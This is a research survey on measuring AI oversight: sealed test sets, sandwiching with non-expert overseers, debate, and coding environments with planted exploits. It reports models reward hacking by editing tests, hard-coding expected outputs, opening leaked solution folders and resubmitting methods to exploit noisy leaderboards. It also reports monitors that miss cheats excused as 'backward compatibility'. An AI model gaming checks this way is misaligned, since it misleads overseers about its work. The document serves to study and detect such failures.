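The production row is harder to interpret because it seems to involve a different method. Anthropic's announcement calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as one that estimates where the weak labels are likely to be wrong, which scored 0.78 on chat. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they measured the large model's preferences too crudely, with a single forced choice between A and B. The result shows that one good small-scale method failed to transfer at the first attempt, but it is little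 evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

### Why out-of-distribution splits missed some shortcuts

All three tasks had an out-of-distribution split. The mathematics split used problems from a different competition, and the coding split used harder problems. Yet some methods that ignored the weak supervisor did well on both splits. On mathematics, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On coding, they grouped solutions by the AI model that had apparently written them, and some groups were correct more often than others.

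Splitting the data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the other side of the split. The most common answer is often right in any competition, so testing on a different competition doesn't expose that shortcut. Using harder coding problems doesn't help either if the same models wrote the solutions in both splits, because authorship remains a clue to which solutions are correct. Solutions by entirely different models would have tested that shortcut better, but the researchers would have had to think of it first, and none of them had predicted either shortcut. They had balanced correct and incorrect solutions at each level of difficulty to remove a clue they did foresee. They recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

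### Separate data for optimising, choosing and reporting

A second Anthropic study separates these uses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection). Each failure had three kinds of test:

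- Between three and five benchmarks that the agents optimised. The agents knew their names and saw aggregate scores, but never the test examples.
- One hidden benchmark, which the agents did not know about. The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods.
- An audit with a tool called Petri, in which one AI model invents situations and talks to the trained model over several turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The researchers selected nothing on the main study's audits.

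Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, which removed the easiest way to learn individual labels. Each model was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed on each benchmark, and these fractions were combined with a geometric mean. A method scored zero overall if its model did no better than the untrained one on even one benchmark.

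On all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selection on the hidden benchmark did not bias this comparison, because the method was chosen by its leaderboard rank alone. The chosen methods also did better in almost every audit, and their gains on the hidden benchmark carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues point out that the winning leaderboard scores are biased upwards, because the scores are noisy and each winner is the best of roughly 150 methods. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard. The agents also beat the ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked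 on, but the bias complicates this comparison because the humans had no chance to iterate.

For two failures, the researchers audited methods from across the leaderboard. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| | Untrained model | Bottom of leaderboard | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

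Methods at the top of the leaderboard were barely safer than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have no more useful information to provide, that the small models may have reached their limit, or that returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale. Selection on noise could also contribute, since it raises the top method's score without making the method safer. Four methods tested on each of two failures are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

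Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winner closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score there, but on one other benchmark it closed only 2.0%, and on another the distance grew by 11.9%. When three teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, their winners' average change on unseen benchmarks was also within 0.03 of zero.

However, the hidden tests are narrow. Chen and colleagues chose each hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones, so a method that stops a model from lying under pressure might not stop it from lying on instruction. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising.

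An audit also stops being a test once a model is trained against it. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against Petri audits, and the trained model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That 65% is a proxy score, even though the main study used the same tool for its unselected test.

### Holding out whole requirements

One hidden benchmark per failure is a very small sample of what people want. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose treating requirements as a population to sample from. Each requirement has a loss measure, a range of situations and a threshold for acceptable loss, and exceeding one requirement can't make up for failing another. A self-driving car might have one requirement for stop signs and another for rare hazards. Developers train on some requirements and test on others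 drawn at random from the same population.

They define the misalignment gap as

G = average violation across all requirements − average violation across training requirements

A model that violates every requirement equally badly has a gap G of zero, so a small gap does not mean that the system is good. Developers need both a small gap and small violations on the training requirements.

Certifying a finished system directly takes fewer requirements than estimating the gap. Suppose developers want to rule out that more than 5% of requirements are violated by a margin of over 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. They draw 120 fresh requirements and test each on 35 fresh examples. A system that bad has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120. A good system can still fail if it only just meets some of its thresholds. Estimating the gap, G, to within 0.05 at the same confidence takes about 14,000 fresh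 requirements with the simplest of the proposed estimators. In the worst case, the number of requirements any method needs grows with the inverse square of the error.

The guarantee covers only the population that the developers sampled. A hundred near-copies of one requirement leave most of the task untested, and an AI model that writes the requirements may share blind spots with the system under test. Developers also have to finalize the system before they draw the sample. If they use the result to modify the system or to choose between versions, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua require a fresh evaluation or an analysis that accounts for the selection.

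### A schedule for sealed sets

Studies of automated research already contain most of the rules a schedule needs. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) treats a held-out result as ordinary feedback once it has guided a revision, and requires fresh data to test the revised system. *Hard to Fool* (2026), which has a language model search for trading strategies, fixes its rules, budgets and datasets before the first proposal. In one case, the search used market data from 2016 to 2021, validation used 2022 to 2024, and the final test began in 2025. The software writes a permanent record before it opens the final data, and those data count as used even if it crashes after writing the record.

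*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) builds the final test set only after the agent has finished, so the set can't leak from the workspace. If the underlying data are public, an agent with internet access could still assemble the set itself. The paper therefore also recommends cutting off internet access during the search.

Before an oversight experiment with twelve weekly rounds begins, a custodian outside the team could draw three sealed sets of 2,000 items at random from the same pool and write down the scheduled dates.

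| Set | Opening date | Versions to score | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working set | Any time | Any | Full scores, which count as proxy scores |
| Sealed set 1 | End of week 4 | Week 4 only | Continue or stop |
| Sealed set 2 | End of week 8 | Week 8 only | Continue or stop |
| Sealed set 3 | End of week 12 | All thirteen, from the untrained start to week 12 | Full scores |
| New-source set | Week 14 | Week 12 only | Full scores |

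The custodian uses the first two sealed sets to stop a run that has gone badly wrong, meaning its gold score is below a minimum fixed in advance. Releasing the scores would bring gold labels into the process the experiment is supposed to measure. A company improving a live product may need the scores anyway. If so, the opened set joins the working set, and only the next sealed set can show whether the repair worked.

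The curve is measured on sealed set 3 after training has ended, so scoring thirteen saved versions on the same items can't influence any of them. The error to allow for rises only from 3.0 to 4.0 points under the bound for fixed methods. Comparing one set with another is less precise for small changes, because at an accuracy of about 80%, chance alone can easily separate two sets of 2,000 items by 2.5 points. That is more than the entire change between the last two rounds of the closing case described at the start.

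The new-source set can reveal shortcuts that would also work on a random draw from the original pool. The custodian builds it after week 12, using different authors and a different labelling procedure, and gives the agents no access to it. A large fall in scores on this set should be investigated, because either a shortcut or a harder set could cause it. Any set that someone opens early counts as used, and the custodian replaces it with a spare that was drawn from the original pool at the start.

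## Sandwiching: non-expert overseers checked against expert answers

A sealed test set is useful only if somebody can label it correctly. Oversight is hardest when the system knows more than its overseers and none of them can label the test set correctly. Sandwiching recreates this situation with overseers who know less than the model, while experts who know more than the model mark the results.

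### The proposal and its roles

Cotra (2021) began *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* by asking how people who know less medicine than GPT-3 could get its best health advice, and how they would know that they had. GPT-3 had absorbed a great deal of medical knowledge, but when people asked it for health advice, it tended to imitate a random internet user.

Cotra suggested placing the model between two groups of people, one less capable than it at the task and one more capable. In one example, expert programmers train a model to write short functions, and people who can't code then look for a way to train it to the same standard. In another, people who speak only English or only French try to train a translation model as good as one trained by bilinguals.

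Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned sandwiching into a protocol in which the experts take part only at the end. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires and aren't allowed to use anything the experts have written. The model has most of that knowledge and skill but doesn't reliably apply it.

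The protocol has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get good work out of the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with what the same model does under their own supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any version works, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

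The goal is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the results once models surpass the experts. The non-experts' decision about when to stop is therefore part of the test, since a group that stops too early has failed even if its method was improving. Reusing the same expert labels in the outer loop also makes them a less reliable test, as with any reused test set, so the final evaluation needs new questions.

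### What people and a model achieved in 2022

Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler. Participants could talk to the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. A five-minute limit prevented participants from reading a whole story.

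| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals using the model scored 14.6 points below the expert estimate on MMLU and 16.7 points below it on QuALITY. They closed 55% and 63% of the gap between unaided people's scores and the expert estimate, but only 40% and 37% of the gap between the model's best score on its own and that estimate. The second comparison is a better measure of what the people added.

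The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. This overconfidence would probably lead them to end an inner loop too soon.

Two choices make the result harder to interpret. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers never would, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one of the five participants on each task because those two people scored 84% and 89% unaided, higher than the model. Sandwiching requires participants who are less accurate than the model, but dropping these two removed people whom the model was least likely to help.

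### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People can beat both their unaided score and the model's without overseeing anything. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives an expected score of about 57. The model also gets 57 right, spread about evenly across the questions the person knows and those they don't. If the person answers the 43 they know and copies the model's answers to the rest, their expected score rises to about 75.

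| | 43 questions the person knows | 57 questions the person doesn't know | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 43 | 14 | 57 |
| Model alone | 24 | 33 | 57 |
| Person with the model | 43 | 33 | 76 |

The pair scores 19 points more than either alone, even though the person accepted all 24 wrong answers they looked at. The totals are also very close to the MMLU results of 57.2%, 57.2% and 75.4%. This match doesn't prove that the participants behaved this way, and several described cross-examining the model, but the headline result would look the same if they had deferred to it. The same arithmetic predicts 72% on QuALITY, below the 76.8% that people achieved, so something else probably helped there, such as getting better answers from the model than a direct question does.

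Deferral stops helping as the model improves. If a stronger model gets all 43 of the person's questions right and 50 of the others, it scores 93 with or without the person, who catches none of its seven mistakes.

The control is to record each participant's own answer and confidence first, record the model's direct answer to the same question, and calculate the accuracy participants would have reached by deferring to the model. Only accuracy above that level is evidence of oversight. The 2022 experiment doesn't allow this comparison question by question, because people answered different questions with and without the model.

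In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of deferral in the original transcripts. On MMLU, participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference. The MMLU pattern is only suggestive of deferral, because people may also have talked longer about harder questions.

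### Two experiments with less room for deferral

Recchia and colleagues then asked 192 people two-option questions that few of them could answer themselves, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning a GPT-3.5 model. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by copying them.

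Each participant saw exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly. Their final answers were correct on 72 of these 192 questions, fewer than expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had found contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies.

The overall accuracy implies that participants kept about 82% of the model's right answers. Correcting mistakes therefore gained them about 9 points, while abandoning right answers cost about 13. In general, overseers beat plain deference only if

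c ÷ (1 − r) > a ÷ (1 − a)

where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that they correct, and r is the share of its right answers that they keep. With a model that is right 75% of the time, they must correct wrong answers more than three times as often as they reject right ones. At 95%, the ratio rises to 19.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. They did not do significantly better overall, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong.

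The second experiment allowed much more checking. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%. Ten people without AI help also scored 73%, and the best two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

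After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than when they first read it, even when the answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 per correct answer in the second wave didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims. A wrong answer with five true statements and one false one could therefore raise a participant's confidence five times.

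These are weak forms of help. Experts judged that only about 40% of the research suggestions were likely to be useful. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about how promising more elaborate methods are.

### Debate with hidden answers

Debate is the best-studied of those methods. Two debaters argue for different answers, and a judge who doesn't know the correct answer chooses between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The experimenters know the correct answers, so they can measure how often the judge chooses correctly under each method.

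In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. With human debaters, the judges reached 84% accuracy, only 8.5 points below the estimated upper bound. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after AI models had argued over them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and recruited 507 people across five experimental conditions.

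| Human judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human debaters | – | 84% | – | 74% |
| Hidden story, AI debaters | – | 78% | – | 80% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology claims, AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below chance and finished only modestly above it. Its final score was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but with roughly a hundred judges per condition, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Combining the judges' post-debate votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

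Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because an adviser who is wrong half the time is no more useful than a coin toss. Open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it chooses, is a stronger one. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made this comparison with AI judges. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Automatic checks, hidden from the judge, determined whether each solution was correct. The judge's score was the average of its success rates at identifying correct and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings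 and made no difference in the other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, but a developer could test whether both conditions hold before relying on debate.

However, AI judges are not reliable substitutes for people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop may have been due to chance.

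### Training the model to fool its overseer

A success in any of these experiments shows that the model behaved well enough on that occasion, but not that the overseer would have noticed worse behaviour. Suppose an overseer gives two outputs 4 points each, but a perfect judge would give one 4 and the other 1. Ordinary training would favour neither. If the model happens to settle on the good one, the experiment succeeds without revealing that the overseer can't tell them apart.

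*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tests for this by rewarding the model for disagreement between its overseer and a flawless reference overseer. A simple formula with this effect is

Reward = overseer's score + λ × (overseer's score − reference score)

With λ = 0.75, the good output still earns 4, but the bad one earns 6.25, so the model now has an incentive to find poor outputs that please the overseer. If the model still performs well, the oversight method has passed a much harder test.

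The experiment used a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A small language model gave a one-word clue, and a fixed program then picked words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words picked, out of six. One flawed overseer ignored two of the four bad words, and another underrated how similar two of the bad words were to the clue.

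| How the overseer judges the clue | Overseer's flaw | True score, ordinary training | True score, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the score unaided | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Estimates the score unaided | Ignores two bad words | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Checks words the model says it is aiming for | Ignores two bad words | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Checks objections from a critic model | Ignores two bad words | 2.95 | 2.87 |
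| Checks objections from a critic model | Underrates two bad words | 2.60 | 2.40 |

In the second row, the overseer's own estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00 while the true score dropped by more than a point. The critic nearly removed this weakness by pointing out bad words that the overseer would have missed, but it couldn't help an overseer who saw the right words and misjudged them.

Training does use the reference scores here, but only to help the attacker. As with Rajan's attackers, a poor result shows only that exploitable outputs exist, and a good result shows only that this attacker failed. Searching directly for exploitative clues, without a language model, lowered the true score further, to 1.12 with the unaided overseer who ignored two bad words.

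Debate can also be used in ordinary training, where models have time to learn a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues call its results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking relative to standard training on AI feedback. They also cite a separate experiment in which debaters trained on mathematics became more accurate but learned to exploit their judge.

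### From one comparison to a trajectory

A single sandwiching result gives the gap at one level of effort. To learn which way it is moving, an experimenter can keep the model and the pool of questions fixed and vary only the effort, k, such as the minutes people spend checking each answer. Different people should work at each level, and none of them should learn the answers before the experiment ends. The quantity to plot is

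Shortfall at k = accuracy under expert supervision − accuracy under non-expert supervision with effort k

The first term needs to be measured separately, with experts supervising the same model. The published scores in the 2022 comparison are for experts working alone, and experts might do better with a model.

Here are invented results for a model that is right 75% of the time and reaches 93% under expert supervision:

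| Minutes of checking per answer | 0 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's right answers kept | 100% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Model's wrong answers corrected | 0% | 20% | 36% | 40% |
| Non-experts' accuracy | 75% | 77% | 81% | 82% |
| Shortfall from expert supervision | 18 | 16 | 12 | 11 |

The shortfall shrinks because people caught errors, as the second row shows. The last hour of checking gained only one point, which could be the start of a plateau. But with 1,000 independent judgements at each level, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a plateau from steady progress.

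Existing experiments supply short pieces of such curves. In two of them, the first independent challenge helped but further discussion of it didn't. One group in Carro and colleagues' study scored 52.0% before a debate, 63.0% after reading it and 62.2% after discussing it with other judges. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement brought almost all of debate's benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

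Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, measured a longer curve. Their non-expert is a user who wants a website but can't write a professional specification for it. The system divides the request into a tree of small decisions. For each one, the user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't know" or "don't care". The replies shape later questions, and a model then writes the specification. The specification's score is the share of requirements in a target document that it satisfies.

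With GPT-5, the method scored 0.670, compared with 0.503 after an ordinary conversation and 0.481 from a coding tool that asked no questions. Zhou and colleagues also generated a draft after every five decisions, and scores rose as the interaction continued. Scores followed the same trend when one human non-expert used the method on ten cases.

However, most of the users were simulated by an AI model that had the target document in its prompt, so it could answer questions that would baffle a real beginner. The final judge was usually an AI model too. Nobody measured how an expert would do with the same system, so the curve shows progress towards a perfect score but not how much of the remaining 0.33 better supervision could recover.

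Zhou and colleagues then trained the model that asks the questions. Rewarding it for receiving fewer "don't care" replies, which requires only feedback that a non-expert can give, raised its average score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the target document raised it to 0.559, but this brought the gold score into training, so the second gain is not evidence about non-expert oversight.

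### When the experts are wrong, or no longer ahead

Expert answers contain mistakes. If an answer key is wrong on 7 questions in 100, a group that judges every question correctly will appear to fall 7 points short. Errors that experts and non-experts share instead make the gap look smaller than it is.

Some work may have no agreed answer to check against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Breaking a research question into smaller ones still leaves judgements like this, on which experts disagree, but it can help provided the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original.

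Questions with reliable answers are also unrepresentative of the work where oversight matters most, which is unlike anything in training. Bowman and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had in effect practised the task. Good test questions are becoming scarce too. When Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks with checkable answers, they found that models had already mastered most benchmarks or that the labels were unreliable.

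Researchers can keep using sandwiching by weakening the overseers, for instance by hiding a text from them or using a small AI model as the judge. Hiding the text changes what the experiment measures. Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from debaters supplying quotations rather than from better judgement. Sandwiching with weaker overseers also still needs expert answers for comparison. Once a model surpasses every available expert on a task, researchers can't measure the oversight shortfall there and have to extrapolate from how oversight success changed with capability on tasks that experts could still mark.

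## Environments with planted exploits

A planted exploit is a flaw that an experimenter builds into a task so that a program can log every time a model uses it. This measures one kind of failure without expert answers, which are scarce, and without anyone judging the finished work. The method works even when the model knows more than every available expert, because the experimenter only needs to know where the flaw is.

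The alternative is to search transcripts for signs of cheating, which AI monitors do unreliably. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 3,632 runs in which agents exploited a flaw, tested GPT-5.4 as a monitor. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the agent's actions and their results.

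### Shortcuts hidden in games, code and data

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, placed a small file system around 21 text games. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, one of the files contains the answer. A program sits between the model and the game and flags the run as soon as the model opens that file. The games contained four kinds of exploit:

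| Planted exploit | Games | Average share of runs using it |
|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 13 | 12.7% |
| A bug in the game's rules, visible in its source code | 5 | 34.8% |
| A file containing the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% |
| A file whose text reaches the opponent every turn | 8 | 3.8% |

Twelve models played, and their average exploit rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate on one exploit did not predict its rate on another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but used bugs in 28% of runs, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and solution files in only 10%. In a longer Wordle test, a model that had hacked one game almost always hacked again. Researchers should therefore count each run as one observation, since treating games as independent would overstate the precision of the results.

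Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took the method to 89 realistic coding tasks. They added a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests, as if somebody had left it there by accident, and logged every access. They also varied how much the prompt revealed:

| Instruction | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
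| None | 30.7% | 34.5% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 17.4% | 15.9% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 2.3% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solution or test files | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The second row is the most realistic case because developers can ask a model not to cheat but can't name flaws they haven't found. That request roughly halved hacking in four of the five models.

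Exploits can also be in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) had agents build statistical models and improve a public test score. In one task, the training and test data covered the same users or devices, so an agent could look up a user's typical value instead of learning the general pattern. A hidden test set removed the shortcut, so the public score minus the hidden score directly measures proxy minus gold. On a classification task whose labels were coin flips, the median difference was 25 points in runs that AI judges labelled as hacking and 0.5 points in the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this contrast doesn't independently confirm their labels. They classed 57.1% of all runs as hacking, and a detailed warning about such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 points.

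### Tasks with no honest solution

A model might open a file out of curiosity, so a logged access isn't always a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of this ambiguity by editing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4, the edited tests might require 5, or both 4 and 5. The prompt includes instructions to follow the specification and to stop and explain if the tests are wrong. A correct solution therefore fails, and any pass is a cheat. The best honest score is zero, so proxy minus gold equals the pass rate.

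Some edits left the task possible, so Zhong and colleagues ran the original fix and an empty patch against the edited tests and discarded any edit whose tests either one passed. For SWE-bench, this removed 8.8% of the edits that changed one answer and 3.4% of those that added a contradiction, leaving 349 tasks of each kind. They couldn't run this check on the 103 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, because those tasks lacked standard solutions.

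GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed test answer. Some models edited the tests. Others recognised the test case and returned the expected answer, or created an object that counted as equal to any text.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt changed from the loosest wording to the strictest. On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, an option to stop and ask for a human lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. An experimenter tracking a gap across rounds has to keep prompts and tools fixed, or a change in wording could look like a closing gap.

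Since every pass is a known cheat, these tasks can also show which cheats an overseer misses. Monitors based on Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. The cheats they missed included some that the cheating model had justified as preserving "backward compatibility".

Roth and colleagues ran four models from 2026 on ImpossibleBench, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another coding benchmark for reward hacking, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four on ImpossibleBench but opened the planted folder most often. A gap measured with one kind of exploit may therefore look quite different when measured with another.

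### Several shortcuts in multi-step work

Real tasks usually have an honest solution and several shortcuts that avoid it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) has tasks in four areas: data pipelines, log searches, program optimisation and dataset reconstruction. Each area has six steps, which an agent can do separately or as a chain. The shortcuts include reading an index of answers stored near the input files, altering a timing script and inventing the output of a skipped step.

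Thaman kept weaknesses common in public benchmarks rather than planting new ones, and wrote rules to detect their use. A separate program checks the answers against hidden data. Both checks are necessary because a run can be correct and still use an exploit, as when o3 copied the right answers from the index. The exploit rate is therefore not the same as the proxy score minus the gold score.

Unlike a logged access to a single file, rule-based detection also needs checking. An audit of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms. An audit of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but with a sample that small, nearly 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one, which is close to the benchmark's reported average exploit rate of 6.5%.

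Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. Every model had a higher rate on harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts. The two Claude models rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, although neither increase is statistically significant by itself. Thaman then moved the answer files out of reach, protected the grader and verified intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success barely changed.

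### What the sibling comparison can attribute

The benchmark also includes two models that share an architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from example answers after pretraining, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, and the models share an architecture and pretraining, so the cause must lie in their later training. But the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because R1-Zero also didn't receive V3's supervised training, which may suppress exploits. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce a high rate, since the Claude models that scored 0% were also trained with it.

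Thaman also reports that the gap appears in all four task areas, but the V3 rates seem inconsistent with the stated sample sizes. The rates run from 0.4% to 0.8% per area, yet the sample sizes imply at most about 70 observations per area, so a single exploit would produce a rate of at least about 1.4%. The overall difference is more trustworthy than the breakdown by area.

The LessWrong post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* compares OpenAI's o3 with two earlier versions of it, one from early and one from late in a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. The prompt contained an instruction and a hint that a different answer would earn the reward. The late version followed the hint more often than the early one, and more often than the released o3, which had also received safety training. This ties the increase to that stretch of reinforcement learning,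 though only for one model in a toy task.

### Showing some exploits and keeping the rest secret

To follow a gap over many rounds, an experimenter can plant many exploits, show some to the overseers and keep the rest secret. With 80 exploits, for example, the experimenter could choose 40 at random to show. The overseers receive full descriptions of the shown exploits and can write detectors for them, penalise their use or train the model to avoid them. Only the experimenter's log records use of the secret ones. After every round, the saved model attempts a fixed set of test tasks, each containing one exploit, and the log records how often the model uses exploits from each group.

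A control model gets the same training without the overseers' corrections. Here are some invented results, from the first round to the last:

| Shown exploits | Secret exploits | Secret exploits, control model | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 2% | 30% → 30% | 30% → 30% | Overseers suppressed only what they knew about |
| 30% → 2% | 30% → 4% | 30% → 30% | The improvement carries over to similar exploits |
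| 30% → 2% | 30% → 12%, then level | 30% → 30% | Part of it carries over, and there may be a floor |
| 30% → 2% | 30% → 45% | 30% → 30% | Oversight made the use of unknown exploits worse |
| 30% → 2% | 30% → 30% | 30% → 60% | Oversight held back a rise |
| 30% → 2% | 30% → 4% | 30% → 4% | Ordinary training explains the fall in secret use |

The overseers see only the first column, which is the same in every row. The control matters because a model that gets better at the tasks may need shortcuts less, but it may also get better at finding them.

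These readings hold only if the shown exploits stay open in the test tasks. If the overseers remove them, as Thaman did by moving the answer files, the model's use of them falls to nearly zero whatever it would have done otherwise. The secret exploits should appear only in the test tasks, because training would otherwise reward the model for using them and so teach it to use them. Putting a shown and a secret exploit in the same task is a useful separate test of displacement, since a model that avoids the shown one may look for the secret one. The secret log should also stay sealed until the last round, like any held-out set.

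The number of exploits limits precision more than the number of runs. If rates vary across exploits with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average over 40 secret exploits has a standard error of about 4 points, however often the model attempts each one. Using the same exploits in every round helps, because stable differences between them cancel when calculating the change from one round to the next.

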